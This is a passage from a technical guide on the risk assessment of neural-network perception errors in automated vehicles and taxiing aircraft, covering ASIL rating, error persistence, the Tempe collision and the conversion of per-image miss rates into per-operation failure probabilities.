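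Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines it in terms of an average driver in a suitable condition, while *SAFARI* also includes other people at risk, such as the driver of the vehicle behind.

The three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The standard uses a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262* gives the shortcut of adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Functions with a lower total, or a zero in any class, need only ordinary quality management.

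Suppose the analyst rates the late detection at 50 km/h as S3, E3 and C2. These add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. The false alarm with a close follower might be S2, E4 and C2, because its injuries are milder but close followers are common. These also add up to 8. At 30 km/h the late detection is S0, so it gets no ASIL.

A hazard can have a low integrity level and still have a strict performance target. Werling and colleagues rate the partly blocked lane S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B, the second-lowest level, but their risk budget allows the system to fail in only one of every two million encounters. An analyst who records only the ASIL omits this target, the number that the detector's developers need most.

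### Controllability without an attentive driver

Much of the scheme's leniency comes from assuming that the driver can correct errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. No driver can correct a violent steering movement, so a simple limiter on the steering has to meet ASIL D. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy to correct (C1) and usually needs no integrity level. They suggest that one such failure every 1,000 hours could be acceptable, a rate that a test fleet can demonstrate.

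At Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver need not watch the road but must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within its operating conditions. *On the Application of ISO 26262* therefore predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards. Going from C1 to C3 adds two points, which can raise a function from quality management to ASIL B, or from ASIL B to ASIL D, even though its failures are no more frequent or violent.

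"Generally" is the right word. The driver behind a driverless car may be wide awake, so the false alarm could keep its C2. Czarnecki and Kuwajima caution that other road users often have little control over the event, and a pedestrian with a second's warning has less than most. (Aviation has no separate class for controllability and considers the crew's ability to cope when it assigns severity.)

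*Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) redefines controllability as the ability of the minimal-risk manoeuvre, the function that brings the car to a safe state, rather than the driver, to avoid or reduce the harm. This keeps the table usable, but the analyst may credit the manoeuvre twice, once under controllability and again as a compensating provision. Werling and colleagues read ISO 26262 as counting only the reactions of the driver and other road users. Entering C3 and listing the manoeuvre with the other mitigations is cleaner.

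### Triggering conditions

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as broken parts or programming errors. A detector dazzled by low sun has neither fault, so it falls under ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". That standard calls the detector's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun a **triggering condition**, a feature of the situation that causes the weakness to produce hazardous behaviour. The analyst looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, judges whether the resulting risk is acceptable and, if it is not, improves the function or restricts its use. Testers then test the function under known triggering conditions and search for unknown ones.

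According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the standard recommends reusing the severity, exposure and controllability classes. The decision is based on an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate for each severity class. Werling and colleagues complain that for Level 3 and above, the standard calls for developers to break a whole-vehicle criterion down into component targets but is vague about how.

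They also propose rating consequences using only the conditions that determine the harm, leaving out those that only make the error more likely. Speed belongs in the first group. They put rain in the second because it makes a late or weak braking response more likely but does not change the harm a collision causes. This rule greatly shortens the list of scenarios.

Rain is an awkward example, though, because it shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery at the same time, as Werling and colleagues observe elsewhere. Late detections therefore tend to coincide with long stopping distances. In the pedestrian example, the wet road raises the impact speed from 29 to 38 km/h. Fog might delay the detector and also keep an attentive driver from seeing the pedestrian, which worsens controllability. A condition like this belongs in both the cause column and the scenario definition, and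 the error probability for that row has to come from tests in the same condition.

### Can a limitation have a severity?

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the ISO 26262 classes, without using scenarios, to five general weaknesses of neural networks in driving: poor generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, inefficiency (heavy demands on the computer), lack of explainability, implausible outputs such as cars floating in mid-air, and lack of robustness to small or malicious changes in the input. Each weakness has one table row listing a hazard, three ratings and a safety goal.

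The late pedestrian detection would fall under inefficiency, for which the hazard is a delayed response that makes the car fail to brake or steer in time. This hazard occurs only if the delay is too long for the car's speed and distance from the pedestrian. At 30 km/h, the same weakness causes the same delay without injuring anyone.

The controllability ratings also depend on unstated scenarios. The study covers cars at Levels 3 and 4. Implausible outputs get C2 because a driver can possibly regain control, whereas lack of robustness gets C3 because a car at Level 4 has no driver to fall back on. The ratings differ because the assumed cars differ, so they aren't evidence that one weakness is easier to control than the other. Lack of explainability does not fit the scheme because it produces no wrong output, though it makes other errors harder to find. Pavlitska and colleagues call it not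 directly hazardous.

They acknowledge that the levels rest on their own judgement and not on incident data, and their aim was to identify which weaknesses deserve investigation. The table is useful for that, and an analyst could also take causes from it, but not severity classes. Rating a limitation requires imagining a situation, and a reviewer can't check the rating if the row doesn't state that situation.

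### Weighting errors by the planned path

Speed and distance don't matter if the car is about to turn off before it reaches the pedestrian. Standard accuracy scores ignore this and penalise a detector as much for missing a distant parked car as for missing one that is braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed using a planner to do the weighting. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. The training data were 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They then ran the network twice on each scene, once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects $A(s)$ that the detector found in the sensor data $s$, and compared the predictions:

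$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\;\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position at a time $\Delta$ in the future, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Missing a fast vehicle close to the car raises the score most. On scenes where PKL and the standard scores disagreed, human judges agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

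People's agreement with a measure does not show that it predicts crashes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures with collisions in simulation, although it did not test PKL. The study put 16 detectors in turn into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 routes. One planner-based measure, the average distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detected ones, had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions. The correlation was 0.90 for average precision, a standard score that does not depend on the planner, and 0.955 for a version that gives nearby objects more weight.

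The experiment used only 16 detectors and one planner, so those gaps are only suggestive. It also compared whole detectors, whereas a severity rating applies to a single error, so a measure could do poorly at comparing detectors and still be useful for rating errors. But the result is still a reason to test a planner-based score before treating it as a measure of harm.

Later work sorts the errors themselves. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) splits a perception error into a part that affects the plan and a part that doesn't. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) accounts for the direction of the error by treating a detection as unsafe if it places the object farther away than it is by more than a set margin.

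Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do without a planner. They score a missed object by the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a stationary object $R$ metres ahead, their equations reduce to

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t_{\text{react}})}$$

with a reaction time $t_{\text{react}}$ of 0.3 seconds. By the end of the half-second delay in the pedestrian example, the car at 50 km/h would need about 25 m/s², far beyond the 10 m/s² at which they cap the score. At 30 km/h it would need 4.2 m/s², which their scale calls critical even though the car can manage it. They score a false object by the average braking it calls for multiplied by its duration.

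In tests of three detection systems on two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their critical thresholds, but the rest still need sorting. The collision check ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars with critical scores on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. The score for false objects can also rate long, gentle braking as more severe than short, hard braking. A false object that lasted 24 images and required braking at 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted 3 images and required 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. The second is more dangerous for a driver close behind. These results support Kaul and colleagues' advice to use the scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to validate safety.

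A severity rating that uses a planner holds only for that planner. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) selects the parts of an image that matter to a given braking controller. Reusing the parts selected for a straight-path controller in one that follows curves lowered precision by 14 to 22 percentage points. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), switching to more compute-intensive perception changed the safety result of one published planner in only 5 of 1,440 driving states. The same detections mattered more with another planner, and in 44% of the states where the safety result changed, it got worse. If the developers replace the planner, the analyst has to review the severity column even if the detector stays the same.

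### Counting exposure once

If a situation is rare, that should lower the risk once. Werling and colleagues write the rate of injury in a short-lived scenario as

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario arises, $p_b$ the probability that the system behaves hazardously in it, $p_c$ the probability that a collision follows and $p_i$ the probability that the collision injures someone. Exposure corresponds to $\lambda_s$, controllability to $p_c$ and severity to $p_i$. The detector's errors enter through $p_b$ alone.

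Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and the detector is late in one of every 100 such cases. These late detections then occur once in every 100,000 hours. An analyst might lower the severity from S3 to S1 because pedestrians rarely step out that close, and then also multiply by the once-in-1,000-hours rate, which lowers the estimated risk twice for the same reason.

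The same mistake can occur with the error rate. If a test fleet recorded one late detection per 100,000 hours, that figure already reflects how often pedestrians stepped out. Multiplying it by the exposure again gives one per 100 million hours, which is a thousand times too low. The analyst should check whether each error rate is per hour or per encounter before combining it with other figures.

*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) shows how natural the confusion is. It rates some hazards ASIL C, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads, and argues that the low frequency of the triggering events should count as well. If that means the frequency of the malfunction, the argument is circular, because the integrity level is meant to make the malfunction rare. But the paper also points out that cars seldom travel fast on city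 roads with corners. Because that describes the situation rather than the malfunction, the analyst can allow for it by defining the scenario more narrowly.

Narrow definitions can also be abused. Each exposure class covers roughly a tenfold range, so splitting a common situation into ten narrower ones of equal frequency puts each about one class lower. One ASIL D row then becomes ten ASIL C rows, although the car is no safer. The analyst can guard against this by adding up the injury rates of all the rows that share a hazardous behaviour and comparing the total with the limit.

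## How long an error must last to cause harm

A single missed image does not harm the taxiing aircraft, but a run of misses that lasts until the aircraft reaches the turning leaves the crew without an alert. The shortest harmful run is somewhere between the two in length, and the analyst has to find that length before calculating any probability.

### The FTTI and the intervals inside it

Engineers usually take the vocabulary for this from ISO 26262. The fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the time an unprotected system has between a fault and a possible hazardous event. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection. The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system reaches a safe state or a temporary emergency mode. Detection and reaction together must fit inside the FTTI:

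$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < \text{FTTI}$$

Suppose a control valve jams open and the pressure in a vessel will pass its limit 60 seconds later. A separate shutdown valve takes 15 seconds to close, so the pressure sensor and its logic have less than 45 seconds to detect the rise and send the shutdown signal. A faster sensor shortens the detection time but doesn't change the 60-second fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), because the FTTI is measured as if the shutdown system did not act.

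### The time limit for the sign detector

The stopping distance of about 66 metres used earlier follows from Pai's figures for top speed (30 knots, or 15.43 m/s), pilot reaction (3 s) and maximum braking (6 m/s²):

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_{\text{pilot}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 46.3 + 19.8 \approx 66\ \text{m}$$

Pai also gives 85 metres as the greatest distance from which the system must detect a sign. This leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At constant speed, the aircraft covers the whole 85 metres in 5.5 seconds, which is the FTTI if timing starts at 85 metres and the hazardous event is passing the sign.

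Pai takes the twelve-image window size from Dmitriev and colleagues and explains that it follows from the time available for detection and the detector's reporting rate. Twelve reports in 1.2 seconds would mean ten a second, which is plausible. Pai does not state the rate, however, so an analyst should confirm it before relying on the durations below.

Braking to a standstill takes 2.6 seconds, which brings the total for detection, pilot reaction and braking to 6.8 seconds. This is longer than the FTTI of 5.5 seconds, yet the aircraft still stops at the sign. The FTTI is calculated for an aircraft that keeps its speed, and an aircraft braking to a standstill takes twice as long to cover the same distance. Taken literally, the inequality would leave no time for detection. It is too strict for any reaction that slows the vehicle, and an analyst can avoid the problem by comparing distances instead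 of times.

The 1.2 seconds also has to cover the computing time. This is probably a small item. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system, the median time to process an image was 22 milliseconds and the longest was 51.6. The assumptions about the pilot and the brakes matter much more:

| Change to the published figures | Time left for detection |
|---|---|
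| None | 1.2 s |
| Taxiing at 20 knots | 4.4 s |
| Pilot takes 4 s to react | 0.2 s |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 0.6 s |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | None |
| Sign hidden until 75 m away | 0.6 s |

The 1.2-second limit therefore holds only if the pilot brakes as hard as the aircraft allows. A pilot who brakes half as hard would pass the sign even if the alert came at 85 metres.

The harmful error is shorter than 1.2 seconds, because the confirmation step needs six positive reports out of twelve. At ten reports a second, an unbroken run of six misses lasts 0.6 seconds and does no harm if the detector gets the other six images right. Seven misses in the first twelve reports prevent a confirmation in time, whatever their order. (How probable seven misses are depends on how strongly they cluster.)

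Seven misses take the aircraft only a short way into the restricted area. If the window moves forward one report at a time and the detector misses the first seven images, the sixth positive report arrives one report late, and the aircraft stops about 1.5 metres past the sign. After ten misses, it stops about 6 metres past. An error just over the limit may deserve a milder severity class than one that lasts until the turning. If so, the two errors need separate rows.

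The timing of a run of misses also matters. A two-second run is irrelevant if it ends while the sign is still 150 metres away, or if it starts after the crew have received their alert.

### Where a hardware definition fits badly

A valve jams at a particular moment and stays jammed until someone repairs it. A detector's errors have no such clear beginning or end.

The first wrong output is the natural place to start timing an error, because the model's underlying weakness is present from delivery and can't mark the start. But a missed sign counts as a wrong output only once the detector should have found it, which the design requirement sets at 85 metres. If the requirement were 100 metres, the error would begin about a second earlier and the time limit would be 2.2 seconds. A tester can mark the start of the error afterwards on labelled video, but nobody in the cockpit can observe it.

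Errors can also come and go, so the analyst has to decide whether one correct image resets the measured duration of an error. That depends on the unit that receives the output. In Pai's confirmation step, alternating hits and misses give six of each, which is just enough hits to confirm a sign. A rule requiring six hits in a row would never confirm a sign under the same pattern. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example, the car cannot recover the distance it loses in a gap, so the analyst should add up the effects of all the gaps.

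The time limit also depends on the scene. Across the 25 system tests in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the detector found the pedestrian in the first possible image once the time to collision was four seconds or less. In one test, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. The car braked but barely slowed down, so the tolerable error in that scene is zero. In another test, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, yet braking slowed the car significantly, so the starting distance alone does not set the limit.

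When the time an error must last to cause harm varies, ISO 26262 uses the shortest time. This often works for electronics, because a diagnostic check can run many times a second, but for a detector the shortest time over every conceivable scene is zero, which no design can meet. The analyst therefore needs a limit for each scenario class in the worksheet, and the system needs operating restrictions, such as a lower speed, where the limit is too short to meet.

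False objects have a limit of their own. Suppose that in the earlier false-alarm example, with another car following 10 metres behind, the false object disappears after $T$ seconds and the first car then holds its reduced speed. The gap between the cars shrinks by

$$\Delta = a\,t_r\,T$$

where $a$ is the braking (8 m/s²) and $t_r$ the following driver's reaction time (one second). The formula holds as long as the first car has not stopped. The cars collide if $\Delta$ exceeds 10 metres, that is, if the false braking lasts more than 1.25 seconds. With a gap of 5 metres the limit is about 0.6 seconds. For a real pedestrian 15 metres ahead at the same speed, the car can afford a delay of only 0.2 seconds. A single persistence limit for "detection errors" would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

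### Experiments on persistence

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied how often a simulated vehicle missed an object and how long each miss lasted. They used Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program, but replaced its perception software with a supplied list of surrounding objects. A random process switched the car ahead between detected and undetected. One setting controlled the share of time the car was detected, and another controlled the average length of each spell, up to ten seconds. The simulated vehicle approached a car averaging 7, 10 or 15 m/s and followed it to a red light. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

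The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off. The longest interval without a detection had a much stronger effect. The vehicle could avoid a collision even when it detected the car ahead only a small part of the time, provided the gaps between detections were short enough.

This is an early result from one driving program and artificial errors, so 75% should not be used as a requirement. The importance of long gaps is more likely to generalize, because such a program can correct its plan with each new detection, and between detections the vehicle keeps moving on an outdated plan.

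Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, found a similar contrast in a simpler setting. They flipped bits in a trained program that moves across a small grid of safe squares and traps. A flip that affected only one step had a negligible effect on how often the program reached its goal, compared with a flip that stayed in memory for the whole run. They explain that later moves can make up for one wrong move. This is possible on the grid because nothing there has momentum, but a car at 50 km/h can make up for a late detection only while it still has room to stop.

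In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated memory bits stuck at 1 in YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, and ran it on 126 successive images from a driving video. When the detector wrongly marked part of the image as occupied or empty, they counted the error as persistent if it was present in at least 10 of 15 successive images. At 30 images a second, 15 images span half a second, which they estimated to be the critical time for reacting to a persistent false target.

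The half second is therefore an assumption, and Qutub and colleagues note that the right figure depends on the application. It is too long for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, where the limit is 0.2 seconds, and stricter than necessary for false braking when the vehicle behind is 10 metres away. An analyst can still use the same method, calculating the critical time for the scenario and multiplying it by the image rate to get the number of images.

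About 1.8% of the faults in the network's intermediate values and 3% of those in its learned weights produced persistent false objects. Persistent misses were much rarer. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary model errors, because a stuck bit lasts for the whole sequence, whereas a miss caused by low sun ends when the aircraft turns or a cloud covers the sun.

Qutub and colleagues also explain why the usual test scores don't show how long an error lasts. Average precision pools the errors from all images, so one image with many false objects can score the same as many images with a few each. A test set of unrelated still images can't show duration either. The analyst should ask the developers for results on continuous video, with the length of every detection gap and false detection recorded separately for each scenario class.

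### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the collision, but did not predict her path correctly.

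The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
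| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An unknown object had no assumed destination, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its past positions. A woman steadily crossing the road therefore kept reappearing in the data as a new object that had not yet moved.

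None of the classifications lasted much more than a second, but until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system placed her outside the vehicle's path under all of them. An analyst who looked only at the classification output would see a series of short errors, but the predicted path passed to the planner at the next interface contained a single error that lasted about 4.1 seconds.

A rough calculation suggests that this was too long. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could change its braking by no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a vehicle at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. Since the first detection came at 5.6 seconds, the system could afford an error of about 3.5 seconds. (The vehicle was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, which the calculation ignores.)

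By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had determined that a collision was imminent and that braking within its limits could not prevent it. The system was designed to then hold back braking for one second, a delay called "action suppression", to give it time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because the system's false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. This left 0.2 seconds, and the design allowed only a warning and a gradual slowdown if full braking could not prevent the collision. The design relied on the operator in such an emergency, but the operator had been looking down until about a second before impact.

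The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber later changed the software to use the tracking history when predicting paths.

Piazzoni and colleagues simulated this failure. A pedestrian crossed the road, and the driving program received a correct detection in every image, but each detection had a set probability of losing its link to the earlier ones. Safety fell as that probability rose. When the probability approached one half, the program could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake.

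This reverses the result for following a car, where frequent short errors were easier to handle. The car ahead is always in the vehicle's path, so one detection is enough to show that the vehicle must keep its distance. A pedestrian at the roadside counts as an obstacle only once the program has computed which way she is moving, which takes several linked detections. The analyst should therefore ask how much uninterrupted history the receiving unit needs. If it needs half a second of history and loses it every 0.4 seconds, errors lasting a single image will disable it permanently.

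### How trackers and filters change the length of an error

A tracker links detections of the same object across successive images and estimates the object's position and speed. Trackers and simpler filters are used largely to remove short errors, but rules that shorten one kind of error tend to prolong another.

| Rule | What it shortens or removes | What it prolongs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object only after several detections | Brief false objects | The delay before the system responds to a real object |
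| Keep a known object for a while after detections stop ("coasting") | Brief misses | False objects, and real ones that have gone |
| Average the speed over several images | Random jumps in speed | An outdated speed after a sudden change |
| Discard the history when the class changes | Predictions based on an earlier wrong class | The time without a usable speed |

Pai's confirmation step counts positive reports without following an object from image to image, so it is not a tracker, but it still follows the first rule. Lowering its threshold from six reports to four would let it tolerate eight misses in twelve instead of six. But a false sign would then trigger an alert after 0.4 seconds instead of 0.6.

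For the taxiing aircraft, that exchange may be worthwhile because a false alert only makes the crew slow down, at least until they begin to distrust the system. For automatic braking, the analyst would have to check the exchange against the limit for false braking. The action suppression in the Tempe vehicle was the same kind of exchange, applied after the tracker with a fixed delay. A one-second delay uses up the whole margin whenever the vehicle has less than a second to spare.

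Coasting works for objects that the system has already confirmed. If a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian for half a second, the tracker can keep moving her estimated position forward at her last known speed, so the planner still receives a position for her. Coasting cannot help with an object that the detector has never found. It also prolongs false detections, because the tracker can keep a false object for half a second after the detector has stopped reporting it.

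Qutub and colleagues applied coasting to false objects but not to misses, which made it easier for a false object to count as persistent. This may explain part of the difference between their rates for false objects and misses.

*CoDANN II* covers the integration of neural networks with classical filtering and tracking in its chapter on safety assessment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote the report with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft.

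An analyst can measure the effect directly by deleting a run of consecutive detections from a recording of a real approach and replaying the data through the tracker and controller. The analyst can then lengthen the gap step by step, and move it closer to the sign or pedestrian, to find when the alert or braking comes too late. The analyst should repeat the test with false detections inserted, and with the object's class changing while it stays in view. Each row of the worksheet can then list the longest harmless error, the speed and distance at which it was harmless, and the tracker settings used.

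## From errors per image to failures per operation

A test report usually gives the share of images a detector gets wrong, while a safety budget limits how often the crew go without an alert they need. The analyst has to convert the first rate into the second. The hardest step is converting the error rate per image into one per sign, because the result depends on how strongly the misses cluster.

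### The units

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector misses a sign in one image, and $q$ the probability that the component fails on one demand (here, one sign that the aircraft approaches). If an operation contains $N$ demands on average and lasts $T$ hours, then

$$\text{failures per operation} = qN, \qquad \text{failures per hour} = \frac{qN}{T}$$

Getting from $p$ to $q$ requires a separate formula. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, calls this formula a "linking expression". The expression bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors, given the probabilities of error patterns in single images. It may differ between operating conditions, because conditions can change how the errors combine.

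False signs can appear at any moment, so they need a failure rate per hour rather than the rate per demand used for missed signs. Werling and colleagues likewise model failures in "discrete mode" and "continuous mode" separately. Suppose the sign detector reports a false sign in 1% of images, independently. The chance of six false signs in a given window of twelve images is about 9 in 10 billion. At 36,000 windows an hour, that makes at most about 3 false alerts per 100,000 hours of taxiing. A reflection that causes false signs in image after image would make this figure meaningless. Pai leaves false signs to future work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

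### Pai's calculation

Pai requires the component to fail on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, a budget that comes from the system's fault tree. The confirmation step needs six detections in twelve images, so seven misses prevent confirmation. If every image has the same miss probability $p$ and the images are independent of one another, the number of misses $M$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$q = P(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

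The factor $p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$ is the probability of one particular arrangement of $i$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the arrangements. For $p = 0.1$:

| Misses in twelve images | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 or more | 299 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

The component fails on about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. $q$ reaches the budget when the miss rate $p$ rises to about 0.124. The main term grows with the seventh power of $p$, so a detector that misses a quarter more images than planned uses up the whole factor-of-four margin.

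The limit on the miss rate also depends on the confirmation threshold. By the same formula, it is about 0.083 if the component needs seven detections and 0.17 if it needs five. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution instead and accepted a miss rate of up to 0.19 with a threshold of five. For that miss rate and threshold, the binomial formula gives 4 failures in 10,000, twice the budget.

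Pai turns the result into requirements for the developers. The detector must find the sign in at least 90% of test images that contain one, and the component must confirm a sign on six detections. Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per window, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. This ratio amounts to 2.2 misses, so any window with three exceeds it. A detector that exactly meets the 90% requirement would have three or more misses on about 11% of signs, even though the confirmation step tolerates six misses. The ratio could serve as a warning level for a batch of tests, but not as a pass mark for each window.

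### Per sign, per flight or per hour

Pai gives the budget of 2 in 10,000 as "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. It starts as 4 in 10,000 per flight, and Pai explains the halving by an average of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. Dividing a budget per flight by two signs gives a budget per sign, not per flight, and the division doesn't use the four hours. The budget per sign is also a budget per taxi operation if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

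The wrong label matters little here, because a miss rate of 0.1 passes either way. If the limit of 2 failures in 10,000 applied per flight, the component could fail on only 1 sign in 10,000, and the highest acceptable miss rate would drop from 0.124 to 0.111. With ten signs per flight, the per-flight and per-sign failure rates would differ tenfold.

Flight length matters earlier in the calculation. The ceiling for the whole failure condition is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, and an analyst could multiply it by four to get 4 in 1,000 for a four-hour flight. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* (*System Design and Analysis*) advises against this for failures that matter only in certain phases of flight. Such failures have to meet the limit in the phase concerned, so the analyst doesn't spread their risk over a flight of average length. Instead, the analyst applies the limit per flight and converts a probability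 per flight to one per flight hour by dividing by one hour, however long the flight lasts. The circular covers large aircraft, whereas Pai takes the ceiling from guidance for small ones, but the reasoning applies to any aircraft that can encounter a no-entry sign only on the ground.

For the detector with a miss rate of 0.1, the conversions give:

| Unit | Probability of failure | How to get it |
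|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.1 | From testing |
| Sign | 0.00005 | Binomial formula |
| Taxi operation | 0.00005 | One sign per taxi operation |
| Flight | 0.0001 | Two signs per flight |
| Flight hour, averaged over the flight | 0.000025 | Divide by four hours |
| Flight hour, by the FAA rule | 0.0001 | Divide by one hour |

"Per flight hour" alone could mean either of the last two figures, so the worksheet should state the number of signs and the divisor.

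### How many test images

A test only estimates the true miss rate. To decide how large the test must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over $\eta$ independent samples lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the true value. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the tester needs

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the distance between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and $\delta$ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent samples. With that many, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than 0.012.

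The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and Pai calls it pessimistic for that reason. A normal approximation would require about 6,800 samples. The bound still assumes that the samples represent the conditions of use, and it holds only for a model the developers chose without looking at the test data. Applying it to training data would require an extra term for the number of models the training could have produced.

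The samples must also be independent, and images from the same approach to a sign are not. A tester who recorded whole approaches would collect 26,393 images in about 2,200 approaches, but would have far fewer than 26,393 independent samples if the images in each approach resemble one another. Taking one image from each approach would require 26,393 approaches, or about 13,000 flights. Even then, the test would establish only $p$. It would not measure how the misses are distributed within an approach, which $q$ depends on.

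### Successive images are not independent

Pai acknowledges that the binomial formula's independence condition does not hold, because successive images are correlated, as are the network's answers to them. Pai argues that the requirements still meet the budget because they are derived from it mathematically. Pai also argues that the formula only sets requirements, so the developers must still verify the component against all of them with realistic, correlated data. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, and treats the resulting requirements as the tolerable worst case.

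The argument from construction does not work for the requirement on single images. If the images of each approach are fully correlated, the detector either finds the sign in all twelve or misses it in all twelve. If it misses 10% of signs, it meets the required miss rate of 0.1 per image, but its failure rate per sign is also 0.1, which is 500 times the budget. Random behaviour lies between the two extremes, but it is not the worst case, because this detector does worse.

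A detector can also meet the budget without meeting the image requirement. If it misses the first five images of every approach and none of the other seven, its miss rate is 0.42, but it always confirms the sign. Meeting the image requirement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the budget.

Pai's appeal to verification is much stronger, because one requirement covers the whole component, which must leave fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. A tester who checks that requirement on continuous recordings would reject the detector that misses one sign in ten and pass the one that misses only the first five images. The 0.1 is then a useful target during development, but the analyst should not accept it as evidence for the failure probability in the worksheet.

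### One hard sign in a hundred

The failure rate can exceed its budget even when errors are not extremely correlated. Suppose 1% of signs are hard to detect, perhaps because of faded paint, and the detector misses them in 60% of images. It misses the other signs in 9.5% of images, so the average miss rate is still 0.1. Assume also that misses are independent across images of the same sign.

For a hard sign, the binomial formula with $p = 0.6$ gives a failure probability of 0.665. For the others it gives 0.000036. Overall,

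$$q = 0.01 \times 0.665 + 0.99 \times 0.000036 \approx 0.0067$$

This is about 33 times the budget, and more than 99% of the failures come from the hard signs. The system could meet the budget with the same average miss rate only if no more than about one sign in 4,400 were hard. At that rate, a test set with a thousand different signs would probably contain no hard signs.

The images are correlated here even though the only thing connecting them is the sign they show. A miss is evidence that the sign is hard to detect, which makes another miss more likely. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes the same mechanism for road vehicles and argues that lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it.

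### Runs of errors as a two-state chain

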